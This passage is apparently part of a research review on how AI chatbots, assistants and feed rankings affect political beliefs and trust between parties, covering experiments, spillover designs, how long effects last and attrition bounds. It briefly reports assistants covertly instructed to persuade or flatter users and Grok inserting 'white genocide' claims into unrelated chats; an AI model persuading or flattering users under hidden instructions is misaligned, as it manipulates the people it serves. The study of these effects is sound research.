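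In an initial survey of 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election, about a third of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, said they had used one to research politics before the vote. Only 9% of respondents named chatbots when asked about their sources of political information, so here too the estimate depends on the question asked.

The researchers then randomly assigned 1,147 people to look up political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Each person researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19), and the other two served as a comparison. After using either tool, people believed more true statements and fewer false ones about the topics they had researched, with almost identical gains. They also moved toward progressive views on those topics, by about the same amount with either tool.

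Participants also rated statements about trust in institutions, experts, the media and technology. Their answers did not change detectably more on topics they had researched than on topics they had not, and the results were similar in the chatbot and search groups. None of the statements were about trust between groups, so the study offers only indirect reassurance. A chatbot that leaves people as well informed as a search engine does is at least unlikely to make them distrust others by misinforming them.

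In another experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic. Neither version changed people's beliefs more than ordinary GPT-4o did. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of one open conversation about basic income. The task may explain the difference, because people looking up facts can ignore a bot's opinions more easily than people whose conversation is an argument.

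The British trials were survey experiments in which researchers set the topics and people used the tools for about 20 minutes. Their comparison of chatbots with web search is also dated. Unlike current assistants, most of the chatbots could not search the web, and search engines now often show an AI-generated summary above their results, so many people who search also read AI output.

### ChatGPT and arguments on Reddit

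People also use assistants to write text for others to read. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for signs of this in 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the three months after it, and used the same months a year earlier as a control. They concluded that liberal and conservative users moved further apart ideologically while their comments became less hostile.

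This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized study. ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so the study had no comparison group without access over the same months. The researchers also had to infer from the style of the comments who had used it.

The ideological result has another problem. The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those in congressional speeches. The table shows how the average score changed from the first three months to the next three in each year. The reported effect is the change in the ChatGPT year minus the change in the control year.

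| Authors | Change in the control year | Change around ChatGPT's launch | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Neither side moved much when ChatGPT appeared. Nearly all of the reported effect comes from the control year, when both sides drifted toward the centre.

Regression to the mean probably explains that drift. Wang and colleagues classified people as liberal or conservative from their comments between June and the start of December 2021, which includes the first three months of the control year. Some people were classified as liberal because they happened to use liberal phrases in those months, and their later comments would look more moderate even if their views stayed the same. The ChatGPT year came after the classification period, so it had no such drift, and comparing it with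 the control year makes the lack of drift look like polarization.

Regression to the mean could also explain why the largest shifts appeared among people who seldom commented. It should be strongest among them, because a handful of comments gives an unreliable picture of someone's politics. Wang and colleagues attribute these shifts to ChatGPT, because those people's comments also became longer and more like machine-written text.

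Hostility fell in the year ChatGPT launched, but the fall is hard to attribute to ChatGPT. It was about three times as large among frequent commenters, whose writing showed the fewest signs of AI, as among infrequent ones. The US midterm elections took place three weeks before the launch, and there were none the year before, so hostility may have fallen because the election was over. Polite comments are also a poor measure of trust, particularly if AI made them polite.

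The study's most useful finding may be that comments that appeared to be AI-written tended to agree with the post they were answering, whether or not it matched the commenter's usual politics. People may turn to ChatGPT mainly when they already agree with a post, so this finding too needs a randomized test. If assistants do cause the agreement, they would make conversations more one-sided within each political group and more accommodating between groups.

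### What a custom assistant cannot reproduce

Outside researchers can control every instruction in an assistant they build themselves, which is why Velez and colleagues could run a clean experiment. But their assistant differed from commercial ones in at least five ways:

- Companies keep changing their models, whereas the researchers kept the same models and hidden instruction throughout the treatment. Companies may also train models on users' reactions. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) uses simulated users to show how assistants could drift apart politically if Democrats and Republicans chose different ones. An assistant that doesn't learn from its users can't drift in this way.
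- A commercial assistant may remember years of conversations. The custom one had only the imported summary and a few months of use.
- People choose their commercial assistant and can leave it for one they find more agreeable. Fewer than one in a thousand of the voters invited to the experiment enrolled, and those who did were more Democratic and more interested in politics than voters in general.
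- Participants earned money by holding ten conversations a week. This probably created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would, though some of the extra conversations may have been perfunctory.
- A few thousand people used the custom assistant, while commercial ones have hundreds of millions of users. Journalists and rival companies watch those closely. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, and it was soon national news.

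Payment probably made the effect larger, while the researchers' restrained instruction and short history with users may have made it smaller. A company could also train a model to be persuasive instead of only instructing it.

A chatbot's memory may matter less than one might expect. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Some chatbots remembered the earlier conversations, some had information from a survey, and some had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it changed mainly because of repeated use, not personalization. The study lasted only five days, though, and didn't test whether a chatbot's memory of people's political identity affects how they see their opponents.

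### How to measure trust directly

Researchers can already run experiments on commercial assistants from outside. In *GPTFootprint* (2025), participants used ChatGPT for a week with a study extension in their browser. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomized experiment in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes one that assigned people to three weeks of either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing games. None of these concerned rival groups, but a trial of intergroup trust could combine their methods with the trust game:

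1. Researchers recruit Democrats and Republicans who already use an assistant, and have them play the trust game with a stranger from each party.
2. Each participant adds one line to the assistant's saved instructions. A random half ask it to include accurate survey results about the other party's supporters whenever they come up. The other half add a line about formatting.
3. For eight weeks, participants use the assistant as they like. The researchers pay them for surveys and never for conversations.
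4. Software on the participant's own computer counts how often the other party comes up, and sends the researchers only the count.
5. Some weeks later, a survey that does not mention the assistant invites everyone to play the trust game again, along with a dictator game to separate trust from generosity.

The main outcome would be how much money people entrust to a stranger from the other party, not the difference between that amount and what they entrust to a stranger from their own party. Participants would know what their instruction said, so some might guess the experiment's purpose. However, the real money and the delay would make them less likely to answer just to be polite.

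The number of participants needed would depend mostly on how often the other party came up. Suppose the instruction raises trust among people who encounter it by 0.08 SD, the average effect in Lowe's review of contact experiments. The table shows how many people each arm would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.6 between the first and last rounds of the trust game.

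| Share of the treatment group exposed | Assignment effect (SD) | People per arm | People per arm, adjusting for the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.048 | 6,800 | 4,400 |
| 30% | 0.024 | 27,300 | 17,400 |
| 10% | 0.008 | 245,000 | 157,000 |

Independent researchers might be able to run the experiment in the first row if they recruited people who often discuss politics with an assistant, but the result would apply only to such people. To study typical users, they would probably need a company's help. A company could randomize which users received a new version of its model first. This would test real updates on people who had chosen the product and were using it without being paid.

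## Spillovers to people outside the treatment

A spillover is an effect of one person's treatment on someone else's outcome. Comparisons between treated and untreated people normally assume that each person's outcome depends only on their own assignment. Statisticians call violations of this assumption interference. The assumption is usually safe in a trial of blood pressure pills, because one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient's blood pressure.

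The assumption that treating one person does not affect others is much harder to defend when the outcome is trust between groups. A Democrat's trust in Republicans should depend partly on how Republicans behave, so a feed that makes Republicans politer could raise Democrats' trust even if no Democrat used it. An experiment that treats a few thousand people scattered across a country barely changes how the other side behaves. It can measure whether the treatment makes people judge the other side more kindly, but not whether widespread use would make the other side behave in ways that earn more trust.

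### How effects reach other people

The most obvious route for spillovers is what treated users post. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) cites a Facebook experiment that let Americans announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. It produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw the message and another 280,000 through their friends.

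A school experiment that did not involve AI found that treating a few students reduced reported conflict across the whole school. In *Changing climates of conflict*, Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow randomly chose some of 56 schools, then randomly chose 20 to 32 students in each to take a public stand against conflict. The schools had about 430 students on average, so only a small minority took part. Disciplinary reports of conflict fell by 25% compared with the control schools. The researchers had originally reported 30% and revised the figure in a later *Correction*.

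People may copy others' voting or a classmate's public stand more readily than a calmer tone online. Brady and colleagues tested an engagement-based feed on Bluesky and did not detect a change in what its users posted. If a feed does not change what its users post, it cannot affect their friends through those posts.

Conversation can spread the effects of AI more directly. Argyle and colleagues surveyed both people in each pair in the chats about guns, so they could measure how an AI assistant affected its user's partner.

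People who find a calmer feed dull may also switch to another app, where they read and write angrier posts. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Spillovers* gives a similar example, in which election monitors at some polling stations may push fraud to neighbouring ones. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge could look for such shifts only among its three platforms, because its browser extension did not record what participants did on their phones or on other sites.

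Creators, who post for a living, may also write differently once a ranking changes for most of their readers.

Finally, warmth toward one outgroup may extend to others, which psychologists call the secondary transfer effect. A Democrat who comes to like Republicans might also become more open to evangelical Christians. A study that asks about only one outgroup will miss this effect, which is not interference because it happens within one person. The effect may also be rare. In Mousa's experiment, Christian footballers with Muslim teammates did not detectably change their behaviour even toward Muslim strangers.

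### Direct, spillover and total effects

Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, write the average outcome as *Y(t, p)*. Here *t* is 1 for people assigned to treatment and 0 for everyone else, and *p* is the share of people treated in the same community. The main effects are then:

*Direct effect = Y(1, p) − Y(0, p)*

*Spillover on the untreated = Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0)*

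*Total effect of treating everyone = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)*

An ordinary experiment estimates the direct effect, because its treatment and control groups have the same *p*. But a platform deciding whether to change its algorithm for everyone needs to know the total effect.

Two invented products show how far apart these can be. Both start from an average warmth of 20 degrees toward the other party. The first is a feed that demotes hostile posts. It makes its own users 2 degrees warmer, and because they then write calmer posts, it also warms everyone in the community by up to 3 degrees, in proportion to the share treated:

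*Y = 20 + 2t + 3p*

The second is an assistant that introduces its users to friendly members of the other party. A user gains 4 degrees from these conversations. But friendly opponents have limited time, so as more people use the assistant, everyone has fewer such conversations, including people who would have found them without help:

*Y = 20 + 4t − 3p*

| | Calmer feed | Introductions |
|---|---|---|
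| Nobody treated | 20 | 20 |
| Half treated: average of the treated | 23.5 | 22.5 |
| Half treated: average of the untreated | 21.5 | 18.5 |
| Ordinary comparison (direct effect) | 2 | 4 |
| Spillover on the untreated | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Everyone treated | 25 | 21 |
| Total effect | 5 | 1 |

The ordinary comparison captures only two-fifths of the feed's total effect and overstates the assistant's effect fourfold. Baird and colleagues call the second pattern diversionary, and give the example of a job training programme that helps trainees get jobs other people would have had. Trainees do better than the control group, but total employment stays the same.

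Treating fewer people does not solve the problem. If only 1% of users had the calmer feed, the control group would be almost unaffected, at 20.03 degrees, but the difference between the groups would still be 2 degrees. The treated users would miss the benefit of having treated friends. The large feed experiments have this problem because nearly all of their participants' friends kept the ordinary algorithm.

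The notation also relies on the simplifying assumption that, on average, only the share of people treated matters, not who they are. On social media, a few prolific users write much of what everyone else reads, so giving a calmer feed to the most active tenth of users could have very different spillovers from giving it to a tenth who never post.

### Assigning whole communities

Researchers can estimate the total effect with cluster randomization, which assigns whole communities, such as schools, towns or clusters of friends, to treatment or control. In a treated community, people's friends are treated too. Comparing the two groups gives the difference between 25 and 20 in the table, but cannot show how much of it came from each person's own feed.

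A two-stage design separates the parts. Hudgens and Halloran set out its theory in 2008, and Baird and colleagues worked out how to plan such experiments:

1. Researchers randomly assign each community a share to treat, such as none, half or everyone.
2. Within each community, they randomly choose which people make up that share.

Researchers can measure the spillover by comparing untreated people in half-treated communities with people in untreated communities. Comparing treated and untreated people within the same community gives the direct effect. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial that used this design in Honduran villages, first assigning each village a share of households to treat and then choosing the households at random. Its "total effect" compares treated households with households in untreated villages, but other studies may define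 the term differently.

The design still assumes that influence stays within communities. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) points out that comparing fully treated communities with untreated ones gives the effect of treating everyone only under that kind of assumption. Villages may satisfy it fairly well, but any way of dividing Facebook users into communities will separate some friends.

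Researchers also have to know what share of people were treated in the whole population, not just in their sample. Baird and colleagues cite a study that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered treatment to 80% of the sample, so only 20% of the neighbourhood was treated. The gap was larger in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where five in seven participants received a new ranking but probably almost none of the people whose posts they read did.

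Two-stage designs need many communities. Suppose researchers have 60 communities of 100 people, and treat no one in 20 of them, half the people in another 20, and everyone in the remaining 20. If warmth has a standard deviation of 20 degrees and 2% of its variation is between communities, the formula of Baird and colleagues gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a total effect of 3.1 degrees, or a spillover on untreated people of 3.3 degrees. The study would probably detect the calmer feed's total effect of 5 degrees but miss its spillover of 1.5 degrees. Detecting that spillover would take about 290 communities, or 29,000 people. If the researchers instead assigned the original 6,000 people individually, they could detect a direct effect of 1.4 degrees but could not measure spillovers.

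To measure how spillovers grow as more people are treated, Baird and colleagues recommend using two treatment shares that are far apart and equally distant from one half. If people in the same community are no more alike than strangers, the best shares are about 15% and 85%. The more alike they are, the further apart the shares should be.

### Estimates from social platforms

Platforms have studied interference for years, mostly in order to predict how a new feature will affect usage. Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, simulated networks of up to a billion users who post more when they see their friends post more. Suppose that each round of influence produces *s* times as much extra posting as the round before. On a network where everyone has about the same number of friends, the effect of a full launch is:

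*Total effect = direct effect × (1 + s + s² + …) = direct effect ÷ (1 − s)*

An ordinary experiment detects little beyond the first term, because the later rounds reach both treated and control users. It therefore measures only about 1 − *s* of the total effect, which is half if *s* is 0.5 and a tenth if *s* is 0.9. Running the experiment longer does not help, because the effect that builds up over time cancels out when the two groups are compared. If each friend has the same influence, the experiment misses even more on networks where a few people have very many friends, as on real platforms.

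These simulations show how large the error could be, but they can't establish its direction. Trencséni's model rules out negative influence between friends, so an ordinary experiment simulated in it could hardly overstate the total effect. The simulated outcome is also how much people post, which may not change in the same way as their feelings about a political party.

Evidence from a live platform supports this, at least for sharing. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) reports two parallel experiments on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. One assigned users to groups individually, and the other assigned clusters of users who interact. With individual assignment, treated users share videos with people in the control group, which shrinks the difference between the two groups. Assigning clusters keeps more of the sharing within the same group.

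*Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes LinkedIn's method for measuring how changes to feed ranking affect creators. Experiments on feed ranking usually assign each viewer to the old or new ranking. This splits each creator's audience between the two, so no creator experiences the new ranking in full. LinkedIn instead groups creators with their viewers and assigns each whole group to one ranking. The creators who fit neatly into such groups are unusual, so the researchers have to reweight the results to represent creators in general.

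A platform could use the same method to learn whether creators write less hostile posts when the ranking stops promoting hostile ones. None of these studies measured hostility or trust.

### Whether feed experiments give a lower bound

Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than their experiment did, partly because of spillovers. They cite experiments in which less polarized users liked and shared less polarizing posts, and evidence that creators change what they produce when an algorithm changes.

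Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect experiments that assign individual users to underestimate collective effects in general, and they object to treating the null results of the 2020 Facebook studies as reassurance about effects on society. They think Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X suffers less from interference because the extension directly changed people's exposure to hostile posts. That is a fair point about what participants read, but the experiment could not show what would happen if everyone else's feed changed too.

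An individual-level estimate is a lower bound only if treating everyone else moves a person in the same direction as treating that person does. The calmer feed in the table meets this condition, but the introductions do not. Bak-Coleman and colleagues themselves accept that overestimates are possible and think studies of measures against misinformation probably contain them.

An experiment that demotes hostile posts in some users' feeds may not show what would happen if a platform demoted them for everyone. The people who write and enjoy those posts could then move to a rival app and become more extreme there, among others like themselves. Writers have no reason to move during an experiment, because they lose only a few thousand readers.

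Creators might also learn to fool the classifier. A commentator who knows that the ranking rewards respect and personal stories can open with "I respect my conservative friends" and then insult them as before. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance because it had mostly learned to detect long comments. If a platform had adopted it, creators could have risen in the feed by writing more. Gaming the classifier would also weaken the direct effect, since users would see hostile posts that had been scored as friendly.

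The platform's algorithm can also respond to the treatment. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed randomly chosen users clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use was still higher weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm learning from users' reactions that they liked celebrity videos and showing them more. Similarly, if a platform promotes friendly political posts, its algorithm may learn which users linger on politics and show them more political posts, including hostile ones. An algorithm that learns from treated users may also change what it shows the control group.

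If a platform began to demote "toxic" posts for everyone, users would also soon hear about it, whereas participants in the Challenge did not know which ranking they had. If one party's supporters believed that the classifier was biased against them, they might trust the other side less. No feed experiment has tested this reaction.

Experiments on rankers that demote hostile posts seem more likely to underestimate than overestimate the effect of changing everyone's feed, because most of what people read in a feed is what other people chose to write or share. But the experiments have not established a lower bound on that effect. The argument is weakest when the direct effect is zero, as it may have been in the Facebook experiments, because changing everyone's feed could then have a large benefit, a large harm, or no effect.

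### Spillovers that AI studies could have measured

The 2020 Facebook experiments offered the best opportunity to measure spillovers. Meta knew who was friends with whom and had long used clustered designs to test its own products, but the researchers assigned users individually. They could still have checked whether the friends of treated users received fewer hostile comments than those of control users.

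Stray and colleagues collected the 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote during the Challenge, but left the toxicity of those posts to a companion study. Their results therefore do not yet show whether people with calmer feeds wrote more calmly, which the argument from networks requires as its first step. If they did, researchers would still need to find out whether the people who read those posts felt any differently.

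In Huq and colleagues' chat rooms, everyone in a session received the same kind of AI help, so the design measured the effect on the whole group. Some of that effect probably passed between people, since the messages participants wrote themselves became more positive when the AI offered cooperative suggestions, and people who used the AI more did not end up in more mixed groups than those who used it less. But because everyone saw suggestions, participants may have picked up the tone from their own suggestions or from other people's messages. A two-stage version could vary whether nobody, half the participants or everyone in a session is offered suggestions, then examine the messages of those who had none.

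Velez and colleagues found their participants through voter rolls, which list addresses. They could have invited other voters in the same households to answer the final survey, to see whether participants had discussed the assistant's arguments at home. But the effect on the participants themselves was so small that the researchers would have needed a huge sample to find any effect on the people they lived with.

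Bluesky may be the easiest place for outside researchers to run a two-stage experiment. Its posts and follower lists are public, so researchers could identify clusters of users, vary the share of each cluster that is offered a calmer feed, and measure how hostile everyone's replies become, including those of people who never joined the study. Condom-Tibau and colleagues warn that isolating participants from one another gives clearer evidence of cause and effect but removes the interactions that make a platform realistic. A two-stage experiment could keep and measure those interactions, but Bluesky's users lean left, which would limit what the experiment could show about relations between the parties.

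## How long the effects last

A conversation with a chatbot ends after a few minutes, so its value depends on how much of the effect remains afterwards. Researchers have some evidence on this. They have very little on whether the effect of a new feed ranking holds while people keep using the feed, which matters more for rankings because a platform can keep one running for years.

### After the treatment stops

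Four teams that tested chatbots or assistants surveyed their participants again after the treatment had ended. The table shows the first follow-up from each.

| Study | Outcome | Delay | Came back | Effect at first | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Democrats' warmth toward Republicans | 1 week | 84% | 0.46 SD | 0.05 SD, not significant |
| Velez and colleagues | Views on social media | 3 weeks | 57% | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD |
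| Walter | Distance from the middle position on aid to Ukraine | 29 days | 70% | 0.39 points out of 7 | Still significant |
| Rabb and colleagues | Belief in an antisemitic conspiracy theory | 38 days | 73% | 13.1 points out of 100 | Still significant |
| Rabb and colleagues | Favourability toward Jews among people who began unfavourable | 38 days | 73% of the whole sample | 7.3 points out of 100 | Not significant |

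Warmth faded fastest. A week after chatting with the Republican bot, Democrats were only 1.03 degrees warmer toward Republicans than the control group (0.05 SD; 95% interval −0.41 to 2.47 degrees), compared with 9.75 degrees just after the chat. Lira Luttges and colleagues also pooled this follow-up with one from their three-arm experiment and found a statistically significant effect of 0.12 SD. The 0.05 SD estimate is more reliable because the three-arm experiment had no ratings from before the chat, so the pooled analysis had to compare raw averages. In the newer study, people who got the Republican bot seem to have started about 0.08 SD warmer by chance, which is enough to explain why that study's raw comparison gives 0.11 SD instead of 0.05.

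Rabb and colleagues estimated persistence differently, by checking how well each person's immediate change predicted their change a month later. They concluded that about half of the effect had survived, both for belief in the conspiracy theory and for favourability toward Jews among people who began unfavourable. This method can indicate persistence where there is none. Suppose two people rate their confidence in a theory at 80% in the first survey. One is 80% confident and gives the same answer every time. The other is really 70% confident, said 80% by chance, and answers 70% in both later surveys. Their immediate changes perfectly predict their later changes, even though nobody has persuaded either of them.

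Comparing people by their assigned condition avoids this problem. On that comparison, the debunking chat still reduced belief in the conspiracy theories a month later, but it had no detectable effect on how the initially unfavourable participants saw Jews. The second result is weak evidence on whether the original 7.3-point effect lasted, because the sample was small. If the 266 unfavourable participants returned at the same rate as everyone else, about 195 were left, divided among three conditions. The margin of error would then be at least 4.5 points, more than half of the original effect.

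Walter took the most care to stop people from answering to please the researcher. The follow-up came from a different researcher account, had a new layout and included unrelated questions, so it looked like a separate study. Participants who had talked to the persuading bot still held more moderate positions on Ukraine. The bot had not initially made them like their opponents more, so the follow-up could not show whether such a change would last.

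Effects on factual beliefs can last even longer. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes two experiments in which 2,190 Americans talked with ChatGPT about either a conspiracy theory they believed or an unrelated topic. Participants whose theory ChatGPT challenged believed in it about 20% less on average, and the effect remained two months later.

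Opinions and factual beliefs have lasted longer than warmth toward a group. The changes in warmth from Kim and colleagues' surprising bots had also disappeared after a month. The effects of contact with real people may not last any longer, since Lira Luttges and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effects of single conversations between Democrats and Republicans had faded within three months. One possible reason is that a fact can settle a question for good, while news about a party can keep changing how people feel about it. But only Rabb and colleagues measured both kinds of outcome in the same people, so the pattern may come from other differences between the studies.

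Earlier attempts to reduce hostility between American parties shifted ratings by an average of 5.4 points on the 100-point thermometer, according to *Why depolarization is hard* (2025), a review by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood that Stray and colleagues cite. Most of the treatments were one-off, and the review raised serious concerns about whether their effects last. The Republican bot's effect was well above that average at first and well below it a week later.

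### Rough half-lives

If an effect loses the same share of its size every day, two measurements are enough to calculate its half-life:

*Half-life = time between measurements ÷ log₂(first effect ÷ later effect)*

Assuming exponential decay, the effect on warmth toward Republicans has a half-life of about two days (7 ÷ log₂(0.46 ÷ 0.05)), and the effect on views on social media has a half-life of about 29 days (21 ÷ log₂(0.168 ÷ 0.101)).

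Both figures are very uncertain. The top of the margin of error for the remaining warmth implies a half-life of three and a half days, while the bottom implies that no warmth was left. The social media effect fell by only 0.072 SD, with a standard error of 0.038, so the data don't quite rule out that it didn't fall.

Two measurements also can't show how an effect fades over time, because steady halving fits any two measurements as long as the second is lower. The warmth may have halved every two days, or nearly all of it may have disappeared overnight, leaving a small remainder that lasts for years.

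Even seven points may not be enough. Velez and colleagues kept asking about social media for nine weeks. The table compares their results with two possible patterns. In one, the effect halves every four weeks. In the other, it drops as soon as the treatment ends and then stays at 0.067 SD, the average of the six later measurements. (The first figure is 0.173 instead of 0.168 because the researchers standardized it differently for this comparison.)

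| Weeks after the first survey | Measured effect (SD) | Halving every four weeks | Drop to a constant level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.103 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.051 | 0.067 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| 9 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.067 |

Each measurement has a standard error of about 0.04, so the data fit both patterns. But after a year, the remaining effect would be practically zero under the first pattern and 0.067 SD under the second.

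The two half-lives also don't show that an assistant's effects last 13 times as long as a chatbot's, because one is for a feeling about a rival group and the other is for opinions about a technology. The Democrats had a single five-minute chat, whereas the assistant promoted social media for up to nine days and was still promoting it when the researchers took their first measurement.

### Repeating the treatment

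Lira Luttges and colleagues point out that people can talk to a bot again whenever they like, but they leave it to future work to test whether repetition builds lasting warmth. A half-life gives a rough idea of what to expect. If every conversation has the same effect *E*, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect is left when the next conversation takes place, the effect just after each one eventually levels off at:

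*E ÷ (1 − r)*

With weekly chats, *r*, the share of the effect left by the next chat, would be about 0.11. Warmth would rise to about 11 degrees after each chat, hardly more than after the first, and fall to about 1 degree before the next. If people talked to the bot every two days, about half the effect would remain at each new chat and the peak would roughly double. Even that estimate is probably too high, because a bot can correct the same mistaken belief only once.

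The eight-week experiment on basic income is the closest test of repeated exposure, though it concerned a policy rather than trust between groups. Its weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up. In an unplanned comparison from the final survey, Velez and colleagues found a larger effect among people whose conversations had recently given the assistant a chance to argue its side. The effect was 0.122 SD for people whose conversations gave it that chance on the day of the survey and 0.059 SD for those whose conversations did so in the previous week, compared with 0.034 SD overall. Rapid fading would produce this pattern, but so could differences between people who often discuss money with an assistant and those who don't.

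The registered plan included another survey four weeks later, but the researchers cancelled it because the first effect was so small. As a result, they also didn't measure how long the much larger effect of the single open conversation lasted.

### While the treatment continues

Stray and colleagues argue that their feed rankings had smaller but more sustainable effects than one-off treatments. They say industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so their six-month experiment "likely captured equilibrium effects", meaning effects that had settled at the level they would keep for as long as the ranking ran.

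The experiment could not test whether the effect lasts after the ranking is removed, because the rankers were still running during the last survey. People may have become as hostile as before within days of getting their old feeds back. A platform could avoid this problem by leaving the ranking on, which is an advantage over a chat.

The evidence that the effect had settled is also weak. Three of the five rankers started late, so their users would barely have finished adjusting by the January survey. The main estimate also includes the survey from the week before the election, when the rankers had been running for only one to two months. That survey supplied about 60% of the later answers. The three-month rule is about how users adjust to an algorithm, and feelings about political parties may take more or less time to settle.

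A direct test would compare the effects in the two surveys to see whether they were growing, stable or fading. With this sample, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 0.05 SD, almost twice the size of the effect. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the election campaign ended between the surveys.

### People who do not come back

Attrition is the loss of participants before the last measurement. If the treatment and control groups lose similar people, the follow-up is less precise and describes only those who return. If they lose different people, the estimated effect can be wrong. For example, if the Republican bot irritated the most hostile Democrats so much that they skipped the second survey, the remaining treatment group would be warmer toward Republicans than the remaining control group, even if the chat had changed nobody's mind. If the bot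 instead drove away people who liked Republicans, a real effect could go undetected.

Lira Luttges and colleagues report that about 82% of the Republican-bot group and 85% of the control group returned, a difference that was not significant. Those who didn't return were about five years younger on average than those who did. To correct for such differences, the researchers gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones. This changed the estimate only from 1.03 to 1.10 degrees, but weighting can correct only for measured traits.

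Walter used a different check and found that the bot's immediate effect was nearly the same among people who later returned as in the full sample, so the returning participants were not just those who had been easiest to persuade. The check can't show whether the participants who didn't return kept their more moderate positions.

### Putting bounds on the effect

Researchers can also calculate how far the missing answers could change the result. The most cautious method fills them in with the most extreme values possible. For the lowest possible effect, everyone missing from the treatment group gets 0 degrees and everyone missing from the control group gets 100. For the highest, the values are reversed. The distance between the two bounds is:

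*Width = length of scale × (share missing from treatment group + share missing from control group)*

For the Republican bot, the range is 100 × (0.18 + 0.15), or 33 degrees wide, which is far too wide to be useful. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where about 60% of the sample did not answer the January survey, the range for a single thermometer rating would be 120 degrees wide, compared with 200 degrees if there were no data at all.

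A method known as Lee bounds gives a narrower range by adding an assumption. It assumes that the treatment can make people less likely to return or more likely to return, but cannot do both to different people. For the Republican bot, the calculation would go as follows:

1. The control group had the higher return rate, by 3.5 percentage points. That is about 4% of its returning members, or 20 of 495 people.
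2. Researchers remove the 20 warmest people from the control group and compare the groups again, which gives the highest plausible effect.
3. They put those people back, remove the 20 coldest instead, and get the lowest plausible effect.

The published results don't include individual ratings, so the possible bias from attrition can only be estimated roughly. If the returning control group averaged 20 degrees, with its 20 warmest members averaging 80 and its 20 coldest all answering 0, the bounds around the estimate of 1.03 degrees would be about 0.2 and 3.6. These bounds are for the effect on people who would have returned whichever bot they got, and sampling error would widen them. Even so, the upper bound is far below the original 9.75 degrees, so attrition probably doesn't explain why most of the warmth disappeared.

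When both groups return at the same rate, as in the basic income experiment, Lee bounds narrow to a single number. That number then depends entirely on the method's assumption, because different kinds of people may still have returned in each group. Velez and colleagues therefore also compared the respondents in each group on 20 traits and found no detectable differences.

### When to measure

One experiment could answer both questions about a feed or an assistant if researchers randomized when the treatment ends:

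1. Everyone answers the same questions before the treatment starts, including a trust game with a stranger from the other party.
2. The researchers survey the treatment and control groups after one, three and six months. This shows whether the effect grows, holds or fades during use.
3. After six months, they switch the treatment off for a random half of the treatment group.
4. They survey everyone again one week, one month and three months later, in a study that looks unrelated.
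5. They pick a random sample of those who don't answer and make a special effort to reach them, for instance by phone and with higher payment. This narrows the bounds much more cheaply than pursuing everyone.

Comparing the control group with people whose treatment was withdrawn would show how much of the effect lasts, and comparing those people with participants who kept the treatment would show what continued use adds. For a single chat, researchers could instead give each participant a random follow-up date between one day and three months later. This would show how the effect fades over time without surveying anyone so often that the questions themselves remind people of the chat.

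Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that a new ranking makes people 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, as demoting hostile posts did on X, and that half of this effect remains three months after the ranking ends. With a standard deviation of 20 degrees and a correlation of 0.8 between the first and last ratings, researchers would need about 2,050 people per group in the final survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the remaining effect. If 30% drop out, they would have to start with about 2,900 in each of the three groups.

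## Ethics review and what it rules out

The most direct way to find out whether a hostile feed destroys trust would be to give thousands of people one for a year without telling them. A university ethics committee would almost certainly reject this experiment. Ethics rules limit what researchers can do to people and how much they can hide from them, which affects the evidence on AI and trust between groups.

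### What a review board decides

A review board is a committee, usually at a university, that examines studies of people before they begin. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) describes the board's main tasks as checking that the risks are as low as possible and reasonable given the benefits, and that participants understand what they are agreeing to.

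Participants in these experiments may become angrier, come to believe something false or have their politics exposed in a data leak, but the risks are rarely physical. Ethics boards also decide how much researchers may hide from participants. Researchers commonly withhold the hypothesis so that people don't change their behavior to fit it. Deception goes further by giving them a false belief, such as that a bot is human. Researchers must usually debrief participants afterwards, explaining what happened and correcting anything false.

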